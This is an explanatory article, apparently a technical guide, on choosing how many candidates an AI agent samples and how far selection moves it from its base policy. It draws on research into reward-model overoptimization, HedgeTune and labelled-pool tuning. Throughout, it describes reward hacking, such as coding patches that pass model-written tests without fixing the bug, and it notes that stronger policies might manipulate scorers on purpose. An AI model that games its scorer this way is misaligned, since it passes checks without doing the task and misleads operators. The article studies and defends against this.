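# How to set sample and divergence budgets for a deployed AI agent

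## What do sample and divergence budgets limit, and why does an agent need them?

An AI agent is a language model, or a similar model, that takes actions through tools or a robot body over several steps. In many agents, the software around the model draws several candidate answers or actions, an automatic scorer ranks them, and the agent uses the top one. This usually helps because several attempts are more likely than one to include a good candidate. But scorers make mistakes, and choosing the highest score from many candidates also favors those the scorer overrates most.

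A *sample budget* caps the number of candidates an agent may draw for one decision. A *divergence budget* caps the statistical distance between the agent's behaviour with selection among those candidates and the model's behaviour without it. The operator, the company or developer that configures and runs the agent, either sets each limit or uses a default chosen by someone else.

### A coding agent that submits its best-scoring patch

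In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) ran a bug-fixing agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The agent made 16 separate attempts at each task, each ending in a patch (a proposed change to the code). A second model explored the repository and wrote tests for the bug, and the patch that did best on those tests became the submission.

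The *base policy* is the model's ordinary behaviour, which is to make one attempt with no selection. The *scorer* is the set of model-written tests. *Best-of-n* means drawing n candidates from the base policy and keeping the one the scorer ranks highest. Here, n = 16. *Held-out quality* is performance on the benchmark's own hidden tests, which played no part in the choice.

With Qwen3-Coder as the base policy, a patch picked at random from the 16 solved 39.6% of tasks, and the patch that the written tests ranked first solved 49.0%, a gain of about nine points. At least one of the 16 patches was correct on 65.6% of tasks, so on roughly one task in six the agent submitted a wrong patch when a correct one was available.

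Errors of this size are normal for tests that models write. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) replayed such tests against 82,579 patches already known to be correct or wrong. Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones; for Claude Fable 5.1, the figures were 83.74% and 62.19%. The benchmark leaves out the easiest tasks, so everyday results may be better. One test, for a bug in the Caddy web server, accepted wrong patches because it ignored the order of network addresses, which the official tests check. It also rejected correct patches because it required an error message that wasn't specified in the bug report. In an earlier experiment with other tools, *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated tests (21.8%) failed the hidden ones.

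Drawing more candidates makes the pool more likely to contain a good one, but it doesn't make the scorer better at recognizing it. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, call these two factors *coverage* and *identifiability*. Their coding agent solved 67.0% of tasks in a single run. Eight runs produced at least one correct patch on 79.0% of tasks, and their selector chose a correct one on 76.4%, capturing 9.4 of the 12 percentage points available.

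The value of sampling more runs depends heavily on the scorer. *SWE-World* (2026) ranks runs of one coding agent with three learned scorers. With the best scorer, the success rate climbed from 55.0% with one run to 68.2% with eight, and was still rising. With another, it stopped improving at around five runs, and with the third, it fluctuated from three runs onward. The success rate ended below 60% with both of the weaker scorers.

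### Measuring the distance from the base policy

Counting candidates is simple, but the count doesn't carry over to other ways of pushing on a score, such as further training. For that, researchers use *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). Write p(y) for the probability that the base policy produces output y, and q(y) for the probability that the agent ends up using y after selection. Then

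KL(q‖p) = the average of log [q(y)/p(y)] over outputs y drawn from q.

The divergence is the logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplies an output's probability, averaged over the outputs the agent actually uses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If selection changes nothing, the divergence is 0. If it discards the worse-scoring half of all outputs and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

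For best-of-n there is a well-known formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula for the divergence between best-of-n sampling and a single draw, log n − (n − 1)/n, depends only on how outputs rank by score. Each possible output has a percentile u between 0 and 1. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed, while for the best of n draws it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws. It is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Divergence grows slowly with n, so going from 64 candidates to 1,000 adds less than 3 nats.

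For years papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when each output is improbable and n is small enough that repeats are rare.

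That condition holds for whole patches, which are rarely identical, if the scorer also gives them distinct scores. Pass/fail tests give many patches the same score. Suppose a quarter of the base policy's patches pass and the agent breaks ties at random. As the agent samples more candidates, its choice approaches a random passing patch, and its divergence from the base policy levels off at log 4, or 1.39 nats. Held-out quality also levels off, at the share of passing patches that are correct. A graded scorer sets no such limit, because there may always be a slightly higher score to find.

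A divergence budget K is a cap on the average KL divergence from the base policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses it as a constraint when maximizing the expected score. An operator who uses best-of-n can turn K into a sample budget by taking the largest n for which the formula stays within K. This choice is cautious because the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence.

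### The rise and fall of the gold score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of how real quality changes as selection gets stronger. Tracing that curve takes a great many judgments, and human judgments are expensive, so the three OpenAI researchers used a reward model (a model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer) instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they selected answers with a proxy and checked the gold scores of the selected answers. In the terms above, the proxy is the scorer and the gold score is held-out quality.

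Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. This is called *overoptimization*. One of the sample questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a remark about potholes, and the gold score was back up at 0.55. Scores on single questions are this erratic, and the smooth curve appears only when they are averaged over many questions.

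For best-of-n, that average fits a simple form. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, measured from the base policy's level, is

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants to estimate for each scorer. The first term is the useful part of selection, and the second is the damage, which grows faster. Setting the slope α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. The sample or divergence budget at that point is the *peak budget*.

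As an illustration, let α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gain then peaks at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats, or about 148 candidates. Around the peak, the gain changes slowly with the number of candidates. Sixteen candidates give 90% of the peak gain, 1,000 give 95%, and 60,000 give about two thirds. With these constants, an operator who uses several times too many or too few candidates loses little. But the best number of candidates falls quickly as β grows. Doubling β to 0.5 puts the peak at 1 nat, which is between six and seven candidates.

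The best evidence for the form is that it correctly predicted later results. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it still held when they then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They also found that β shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets bigger, and that more training data for the proxy gives better gold scores. The size of the policy, the model producing the answers, mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. In that setting, at least, the budget depended mainly on the proxy.

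Gao and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning against the same proxies, which trains the model itself to produce high-scoring answers. The curve has a different form, R = d(α − β log d), and reinforcement learning needs far more KL for the same effect, good or bad. In best-of-n, divergence grows with log n because every candidate still comes from the base policy. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the result of the last one, and divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a sound measure within one method but a bad one for comparing methods. A peak at 4 nats under best-of-n therefore can't be used to set a safe divergence for a model trained with reinforcement learning.

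*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same hump in training methods that use no separate reward model. But an experiment that treats a gold model's scores as the truth can't measure how far those scores differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for policies that can.

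Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly broad conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as the number of samples n grows or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover, so a peak isn't guaranteed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) traces the difference to the extreme top of the score range. If correct answers dominate there, more sampling keeps helping. An operator can't tell which case applies from the scorer's average accuracy, and needs a labelled pool, which is a stored set of candidates with both scores and trusted quality labels.

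Most of this evidence comes from models that answer questions, but *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) reports the same mechanism in robot control. As the number of sampled actions, n, grows, the selected action is increasingly likely to be one whose predicted score is too high. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked, helped only modestly at n = 75.

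### Selection budgets and compute budgets

A *compute budget* limits tokens, turns, time or money. It differs from a limit on selection, though the two are easy to confuse because drawing more candidates uses more compute. An agent can think for an hour, take 200 turns and spend a lot of money with n = 1 throughout. In that case no scorer has chosen anything, and the divergence from the base policy is zero. A product setting that caps tokens or turns may therefore not limit selection at all.

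Two agents can also cost about the same to run but apply very different amounts of selection. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) tested both of the usual ways of selecting with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. In the first setup, the agent completed three whole runs and the model picked the best, at 3.50 times the cost of a single run. In the second, the agent drew three candidate actions at every step and the model picked one each time, at 3.35 times the cost. The first setup selects once, which adds at most 0.43 nats of divergence, while the second selects at each of about 39 steps, for a total of up to 17 nats. Neither made much difference to this agent's results. It solved 75.47% of tasks without selection, 75.85% with the first setup and 75.27% with the second. Selection can also be repeated within a single text answer. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*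 (2023) applies best-of-n to short blocks of text instead of complete answers, so it selects more often but runs at about the same speed for the same n.

"Best-of-4" on a settings page can mean choosing among four whole runs or choosing among four candidates at every step. For a 50-step task, one choice among four whole runs gives a divergence of at most 0.64 nats. Choosing at every step generates a similar amount of text but selects 50 times, each time from a situation that earlier selections have shaped. The divergence of the whole run is then the sum over its steps, up to 50 × 0.64, or about 32 nats. The steps add because log probabilities add along a run, and the environment's part cancels because it responds to a given action in the same way whether or not a scorer chose it. Beirami and colleagues proved the equivalent bound for text generated in blocks, which is the expected number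 of blocks times the value for one selection. A single choice among whole runs would need well over 100 trillion runs to have a bound of 32 nats.

The 32 nats are a ceiling, and the real figure may be far lower. At many steps an agent has one obvious thing to do, so all four candidates are the same command and selection changes nothing. People still report the ceiling when they can't measure the divergence directly. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives bounds of 2.87, 9.43, 18.11 and 27.73 nats for choosing among 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates for every 16-token block. One choice among 16 complete answers has a bound of 1.84 nats. The warning about comparing methods by KL applies here too, so 32 nats spread over small steps don't necessarily do the same harm as 32 nats in one selection. But an operator can't measure a peak on whole runs and then use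 the same n at every step.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents in which a separate, off-the-shelf model chooses among candidate actions at every step, before any takes effect. There is some evidence that selecting this often can be too much. Zou and colleagues tested a trained scorer on a subset of 202 tasks with especially variable outcomes. When it chose at every step, the agent solved 67.16% of them, against 68.48% with no selection, a gap well within the noise. When they used the scorer only at the 0.47% of steps where it rated the proposed action worst, the agent solved 72.28%. This was the best of five thresholds, so the true advantage over selecting at every step is probably smaller than five points. They tentatively suggest that selecting at every step didn't help because the scorer was trained on clearly different actions from weak and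 strong models, whereas at run time all the candidates come from one model and may differ only slightly.

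## How is the best number of samples found from labelled runs?

An operator can find the peak budget by collecting many candidates for each of a set of representative tasks, labelling each candidate with its true quality, and calculating what best-of-n would have achieved at each n. Unlike the two-constant fit of Gao and colleagues, this method assumes no particular formula for the curve. But it needs a trusted label for every candidate, and labelling is usually the expensive part.

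### The labelled-pool procedure

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) set out the method in *Whether or Where?*, which applies it to stored answers from language models. For an agent that chooses among whole runs, it goes like this:

1. Collect tasks like the ones the agent will face, and have the base policy attempt each of them K times. The attempts should be independent, use the same model, prompt and sampling settings as in deployment, and each start from a fresh copy of the environment.
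2. Score every attempt with the scorer that the deployed agent will use.
3. Label every attempt with a trusted measure that played no part in the scoring, such as hidden tests or an expert's verdict.
4. Rank the K attempts within each task, from the lowest score to the highest.
5. From this one pool, compute the average quality of best-of-n at every n from 1 to K.
6. On half of the tasks, choose the n with the highest average quality. On the other half, check that this n really does better than the current setting.

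Step 3 includes the losing attempts because an attempt that loses among 16 may win among 4. Step 4 ranks attempts within each task because best-of-n only compares candidates for the same task. Some tasks get high scores whatever the agent does, so a score of 0.9 can be the lowest in the pool on one task and the highest on another.

The last step is there because the highest point on a measured curve is partly due to luck. The n that does best on these particular tasks will look better than it is, and the same error occurs when best-of-n picks the highest-scoring candidate. Gui and colleagues then swap the halves, so that each is used once for choosing and once for checking. They also consider only eight possible caps (1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32), which reduces the effect of luck.

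Some operators already have a pool of labelled runs. For example, the bug-fixing experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues produced 8,000 patches, each with a score and a hidden-test result. These are enough to compute quality for every number of samples n from 1 to 16 without running the agent again.

A pool is much harder to build for an agent that selects among actions at every step. Labelling one action requires finishing the run from that point and checking the result, ideally more than once. With eight candidates at each of 40 steps, each task needs at least 320 continuations. Selection at early steps also changes which situations the agent reaches later, so actions collected from ordinary runs don't represent the choices it will face.

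### Using one pool for every n

A direct way to measure best-of-8 is to run it many times and average the results. Running best-of-n once for every n from 1 to 16, with fresh attempts each time, takes 136 attempts per task and yields only one result at each n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) describes a more efficient estimator, with an example from WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions.

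The estimate is the average quality of the highest-scoring attempt across every possible group of n attempts from the K in the pool. Ranking the attempts from lowest score (rank 1) to highest (rank K) makes it unnecessary to list the groups. The attempt at rank j has the highest score in its group exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the j − 1 attempts ranked below it. Its weight in the average is therefore the number of ways to choose n − 1 attempts from j − 1, divided by the number of ways to choose n from K.

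Suppose an agent wrote five patches for a bug and that, from lowest score to highest, they are wrong, wrong, correct, correct and wrong. There are ten possible pairs. The third patch scores higher in two of them and the fourth in three, so best-of-2 succeeds with probability 0.5. The same counting gives 0.4 for a single draw, 0.4 for best-of-3, 0.2 for best-of-4 and 0 for best-of-5, so two samples are best for this task. Averaging the probabilities over all the tasks at each number of samples gives the agent's success curve.

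The estimate is unbiased for every n up to K, but it gets noisier as n approaches K. At n = K, it uses only the top-scoring attempt on each task. The pool gives no estimate for n above K. K should therefore be well above the largest n the operator is considering.

Ties need care, especially with pass/fail tests. Gui and colleagues give every attempt in a tied group the group's average quality. An agent would get the same quality on average by breaking ties at random, or by always keeping the earliest tied attempt if the attempts are independent. But if the agent breaks ties by another feature, such as patch length, the ranking in step 4 should use the same rule. Learned scorers produce ties too. In the median pairing of task and reward model that Gui and colleagues tested, 73.2% of prompts had at least one tie.

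### Quality as a function of score rank

All of these calculations depend on a single curve. Let u again be a candidate's score percentile among the base policy's possible outputs for the task, from 0 to 1. Let Q(u) be the average held-out quality of candidates at that percentile, and V(n) the held-out quality of best-of-n. If no two candidates have the same score, then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

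This is the average of Q under n uⁿ⁻¹, the density of the winner's percentile, which also gave the KL formula. A candidate at percentile u wins if the other n − 1 all fall below it, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and the factor of n is there because any of the n candidates could win. Khalaf and colleagues based their earlier analysis on this description of best-of-n, and Gui and colleagues credit them for it.

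The formula uses only the order of the scores. Doubling them all or taking their logarithms changes nothing, so a score of 0.9 doesn't have to mean a 90% chance of success. As the number of samples grows, the result depends on a narrower band of top scores. With 64 samples, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores. As n grows without limit, V(n) approaches the quality of the highest-scoring candidates, however well the scorer ranks the rest.

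This is why you can't set the budget from an ordinary accuracy figure. Benchmarks often rate a scorer by how often it ranks a good candidate above a bad one. For a single task with right-or-wrong outcomes, that figure and the base policy's success rate together determine V(2) but not V(64), which depends on a part of Q that hardly affects the figure.

### The value of one more sample

The gain from drawing one more candidate is

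V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the change in Q at percentile u. A new candidate makes a difference only if it outscores the current best. When it does, the winner moves up from one percentile to another, and quality changes by however much Q changes in between. A given percentile u lies in between when all n earlier candidates fall below it, with probability uⁿ, and the new one lands above it, with probability 1 − u. Multiplying the two gives the weight in the formula. The weight is greatest at u = n/(n + 1), so the fourth sample depends most on how Q changes around the 75th percentile, and the 65th on how it changes around the 98th.

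Now suppose that Q has a single peak, so that quality rises with score up to some percentile u* and falls beyond it. Each extra sample brings a gain from the percentiles below u* and a loss from those above it. Going from n to n + 1 multiplies the contribution of each percentile u by u. Since u is smaller below u* than above it, the gain shrinks by a larger proportion than the loss. Once the loss is at least as large as the gain, it stays that way at every larger n. V therefore has a single peak too, and an operator can stop at the first extra sample that doesn't raise V, because no later one will.

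As an example, let Q(u) = 0.4 + 0.4u up to the 95th percentile, and 0.2 above it. Quality climbs steadily from 0.4 to 0.78 as the score rises, and then collapses. With a coding agent, the top 5% might be patches that satisfy the written tests without fixing the bug. The integral works out to

V(n) = 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.4 × n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

| Samples (n) | Held-out quality | Gain from the rising part with one more sample | Loss from the drop with one more sample |
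|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.066 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.616 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.611 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| 8 | 0.557 | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| 64 | 0.222 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The second and third samples improve quality, and the fourth slightly lowers it, so the cap is 3. With eight samples, the agent does worse than with no selection. With 64, about 96% of the winners come from the bad top 5%, and quality is close to its limit of 0.2. But the winner's average score percentile keeps rising, from 50% with one sample to 75% with three and 98% with 64, so the scores alone don't reveal the drop in quality.

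Quality at two, three and four samples differs by less than 0.01, which is too small to detect with most pools. If 500 tasks each contributed one best-of-3 result, the standard error of the success rate would be about 0.02. Using the whole pool reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. A small dip in the curve may therefore be noise, so it's safer to compute the whole curve up to K than to stop at the first one. If several values of n do about equally well, the smallest uses the least compute.

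The best number of samples depends on their cost as well as on quality. If a correct result is worth $50 and each run costs $1, the second run in this example adds $1.93 of expected value and the third adds 33 cents. The third run adds less than its cost, so an operator who pays for the runs should stop at two.

Gui and colleagues cap the number of samples only if the top-scoring eighth of the candidates (four of 32) is worse on average than all 32, measured on the half of the data used for choosing. If so, they apply the best cap on their list, and otherwise they keep all 32 samples. In the example above, the top eighth averages 0.539, against 0.571 overall, so a cap applies. The caps on their list closest to the peak are 2 and 4, and 4 is slightly better.

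This condition prevents needless caps based on noise, but it can also miss real damage. If quality above the 95th percentile in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the top eighth would average 0.659, against 0.586 overall, and the agent would go on drawing 32 samples. Its quality would then be 0.552, lower than with no selection, whereas five samples would give 0.668. An operator with plenty of labelled tasks has good reason to drop the condition and rely on the check in step 6.

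### Curves with more than one peak

The stopping rule depends on Q having a single peak, but an average over different kinds of task may not have one. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. On the easy tasks, 20% of candidates below the median score are correct, all candidates between the 50th and 90th percentiles are correct, and no candidates above the 90th percentile are correct. On the hard tasks, 1% of candidates are correct, but the scorer reliably ranks them at the top.

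The easy tasks do best with three samples, at 0.629, while the hard tasks keep improving with more samples. The average over both groups rises to 0.329 with three samples, falls to 0.147 with 25 and then climbs to 0.433 with 200. An operator who stopped at the first sample that didn't help would settle on three and miss the higher value. An operator who chose 200 would fail on almost all the easy tasks. With a cap of 3 for the easy tasks and 200 for the hard ones, the average would be 0.748.

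Gui and colleagues warn about this kind of mixture and recommend looking at the rank curve for each group of tasks when the average curve has several peaks. They also prove, more generally, that V never has more turning points than Q. If the rank curve turns twice, for example, quality can rise, fall and rise again, but it can't then fall a second time.

The same example shows that a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues is stated too generally. In the version they posted in June 2025, they state that, for any bounded measure of quality, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. The average in the example is bounded but changes direction twice. One step of the proof fails because it relies on a classical theorem about how many times an average can change sign. That theorem requires the function being averaged to stay the same as n changes, but here the function depends on n. The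 conclusion does hold for best-of-n when Q turns at most once, the condition that Gui and colleagues use.

### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues turned their theorem into an algorithm called HedgeTune, which finds the peak by solving an equation instead of comparing values of n one by one. It treats n as a continuous quantity and looks for the point where the slope of V is zero. For best-of-n, the condition is

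∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

This is the derivative of V(n) with respect to n. The factor 1 + n ln u is negative for percentiles below e^(−1/n) and positive above, so the equation compares the quality of the highest-scoring candidates with the quality of the rest. Increasing n helps if the top candidates are better than the rest under this weighting and hurts if they are worse. At the solution, the two weighted qualities are equal. The dividing line is at the 72nd percentile for n = 3 and the 98th for n = 64.

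The algorithm takes a set of candidates with both scores and true quality labels. It converts the scores to percentiles, replaces the integral with a sum over the labelled candidates, finds the root by a numerical method such as bisection, and rounds it to a whole number. In the worked example above, the root is 2.92, which rounds to 3. The algorithm doesn't need the language model's probabilities, so it also works with models that an operator can reach only through an API.

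A root may be a local minimum or maximum of quality, and there may be no root if quality only rises or only falls. Comparing quality at the root with quality at n = 1 and at the largest n the pool supports helps to identify these cases. An operator who has already computed the finite-pool curve can see them directly, and gains little from HedgeTune for plain best-of-n. The equation is more useful for related methods with a continuous setting, such as soft best-of-n, where there is no short list of values to try.

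The main limitation, which Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge, is that tuning needs true-quality labels. They describe tuning as a one-time offline step that requires a small set of labelled pairs. They suggest getting the labels from a language model acting as a judge, or from a stronger reward model that would be too expensive to run all the time. The measured peak is then only as accurate as the judge. If the judge and the scorer both overrate the same bad patches, those patches count as successes in the pool, and the measured peak will be too high.

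### What the HedgeTune experiments found

Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on a toy problem with a known answer. They made true quality proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its highest value is 1. Quality peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. HedgeTune found the peak under best-of-n, where quality rises from 0.19 with one sample to 0.68 with 12 or 13, which tie exactly, and falls to 0.32 with 80.

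In a more realistic test, a small Pythia language model wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, so that all the scores were comparable. A reward model's ratings served as the summaries' true quality. The scorer used the same ratings, except that it was deliberately made to give better summaries lower scores within the top 20%, 15%, 10% or 5%, depending on the version.

Khalaf and colleagues then ran best-of-n with up to 1,000 samples and measured quality as the probability that the chosen summary's true rating was at least 10% higher than a random summary's. The scorer's own ratings kept rising with n, while this probability rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the peaks. Even with the fault confined to the top 5%, soft best-of-n, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring candidate, did about 10% better than plain best-of-n from around 50 samples onward. Because the researchers built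 the fault into the scorer themselves, the experiment shows that HedgeTune can find a peak when one exists, but not how often real scorers have one.

The AlpacaFarm experiment comes closer to that question because its scorers acquired their faults through ordinary training. AlpacaFarm is a collection of instructions and tools for simulating human feedback. Khalaf and colleagues used an existing dataset of 1,000 AlpacaFarm prompts, each with 12,600 responses written by a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. Following the design of Gao and colleagues, they took one reward model's scores as the true quality and trained scorers with 44 million parameters on preference pairs derived from those scores. The training sets contained 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs, either clean or with 25% of the labels corrupted to imitate disagreement between human raters. They trained a scorer on each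 combination with four random seeds, for a total of 32 runs. Each scorer then rated all the responses to 800 of the prompts, about ten million responses.

The results varied, even though the scorers were all the same size. In some runs true quality rose and then fell, more markedly with corrupted labels and with less training data. In others the scorer's ratings matched true quality so poorly that selection did harm from the start, and a single sample was best. In still others quality fell or stayed flat over small and medium values of n and then recovered at large ones, which Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking" and leave for later work. Changing only the training data could move a scorer from one pattern to another. A peak measured for one scorer is therefore a poor guide to the peak for another, even when both are built in the same way.

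The final version of the paper, which Khalaf and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, adds results on math and reasoning tasks, where labelling is easy because the true label is whether the answer is correct. The tests include MMLU Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult exam questions, and use reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. Khalaf and colleagues report that tuning reduced the damage from overoptimization in these settings too.

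### When only preference data exist

Many operators have only a record of which of two results people preferred, not a quality score for each candidate. HedgeTune's equation can't use these preferences directly because it needs a value of Q at each percentile. In this case, Khalaf and colleagues use ordinary hyperparameter search instead, trying a range of settings and keeping the one that works best.

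An operator could run the agent with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 samples on the same tasks, ask people to compare each result with the result from a single sample, and choose the setting that wins most often. These comparisons have to be new. Reusing the preference data that trained the scorer would make the scorer look more accurate than it is on new candidates, so the operator would tend to choose too many samples.

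The AlpacaFarm experiment provides only weak evidence that such a search can find a good setting. Khalaf and colleagues trained the scorers only on preferences, but they drew the curves using the true quality score of every response, which an operator in this position wouldn't have. It is not known how many human comparisons it would take to find the same peaks.

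## How far can a measured peak be trusted?

Gui and colleagues ran the only broad test so far of the labelled-pool procedure on real reward models. They used PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), a public dataset of language-model answers marked right or wrong. Most of the reward models needed no cap, and a few needed a very tight one.

### Sixty-five pairings of task and reward model

PPE covers five tasks: competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general exam questions (MMLU-Pro), short Python problems (MBPP+) and following precise instructions (IFEval). Each task has about 500 prompts, with 32 responses per prompt. The responses come from four models released in 2024, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Thirteen reward models scored the responses, giving 65 pairs of task and reward model.

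For each pairing, Gui and colleagues calculated the *tail excess*, which is the share of correct responses among the four with the highest scores minus the share among all 32, averaged over prompts. They apply a cap when this value is negative, meaning that the top four are correct less often than a random pick. As before, they chose each cap on one half of the prompts and checked it on the other.

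Over all the prompts, six pairings had a negative tail excess, and all six were on MBPP+.

| Reward model (on MBPP+) | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
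| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

Eurus-RM-7B is the only one of the 65 pairings with a statistically clear rise and fall. Its quality peaks at n = 2 and is 0.059 lower by n = 32, with a 95% interval of 0.018 to 0.100. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, quality falls from the second sample on. The evidence for the other two is weaker, and their gains from a cap are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of pairings tested.

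Compared with always using 32 samples, the caps raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.0085 across the 65 pairings and 0.092 across the six bad ones. The six bad pairings account for nearly all of the overall gain, since 6 × 0.092 / 65 is about 0.0085. Four of the six had a cap of 1, which means not using the scorer at all, so those pairings need a better scorer.

Rank accuracy in the table is how often the reward model scores a correct response above an incorrect one, and random guessing would give 0.5. The four models with a best n of 1 are all below 0.5, and the two with a best n of 2 are just above it. An ordinary accuracy check would have revealed these defects, because none of them was confined to the very top of the ranking.

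The formal comparison supports this. A cap produced a clear gain in 9 of the 130 half-datasets. Gui and colleagues measured how well each warning sign identifies these cases using the AUC, the probability that a case where the cap helped gets a worse reading than one where it didn't. The AUC was 0.983 for tail excess and 0.972 for rank accuracy, a difference well within the noise. The spread of the top scores, which can be computed without labels, had an AUC of 0.355, worse than guessing. An operator can therefore use rank accuracy to find out whether a scorer is dangerous, but not to choose n.

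It isn't clear why the failures were all in code. The wrong programs at the top of the rankings were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse and to include a docstring, so they looked more finished. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) similarly found that reward models overrate programs that look right but contain a slip, such as the wrong division operator. Failures that a basic filter would have removed ranked about 31 places too high on average. Both studies used short Python programs, and neither tested whole agent runs.

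### Budgets larger than the pool

The 59 pairings without a warning are safe only up to 32 samples. Suppose two scorers have the same curve of quality against score rank except in the top fraction δ of scores. At n samples, the difference in their held-out quality is at most

(range of quality) × [1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ].

The bracket is the probability that at least one of the n candidates falls in that top fraction. If none does, the defect can't affect the choice. For a defect in the top 0.1% of scores, the limit is 3% of the range at n = 32, 6% at n = 64, 23% at n = 256 and 63% at n = 1,000. So a scorer that gives its highest scores to worthless candidates could still look nearly faultless at 64 samples.

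Adding more tasks doesn't solve this problem. A pool of 500 tasks with 32 attempts each has 16,000 candidates, of which about 16 belong in the top 0.1% for their task. But ranking 32 attempts can't separate the top 0.1% from the rest of the top 3%, so those 16 are mixed in with the 500 winners. Gui and colleagues prove that this limit is unavoidable. For any quality curve measured up to K samples, there is another scorer whose curve matches it as closely as you like up to K but later falls to the quality of a random pick. They advise operators never to extrapolate a rising curve past the size of the pool.

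Large falls in accuracy do occur at larger budgets. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran best-of-n with up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, scored by the OASST reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at n = 512. On the reasoning problems of BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. With two other small reward models, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell. None of the mathematics pairings in PPE had a negative tail excess, but the larger n may only partly explain the difference, because Yu and colleagues also used weaker scorers.

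Public evidence on coding agents covers only small sample budgets. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found no public release with more than about 25 labelled runs of one agent per SWE-bench issue. Collecting 64 runs per issue would take about 32,000 agent runs. An operator who wants to choose among 100 whole runs can't rely on a published curve and has to pay to collect that many.

### Scoring errors that lead to a peak

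An operator who knows what kind of errors the scorer makes can use theory to infer something about what happens beyond the pool. Gui and colleagues treat a score as true quality plus a random error, with quality confined to a fixed range. A very high score can then come from high quality or from a large lucky error. What happens at large n depends on which explanation becomes more likely as scores get more extreme.

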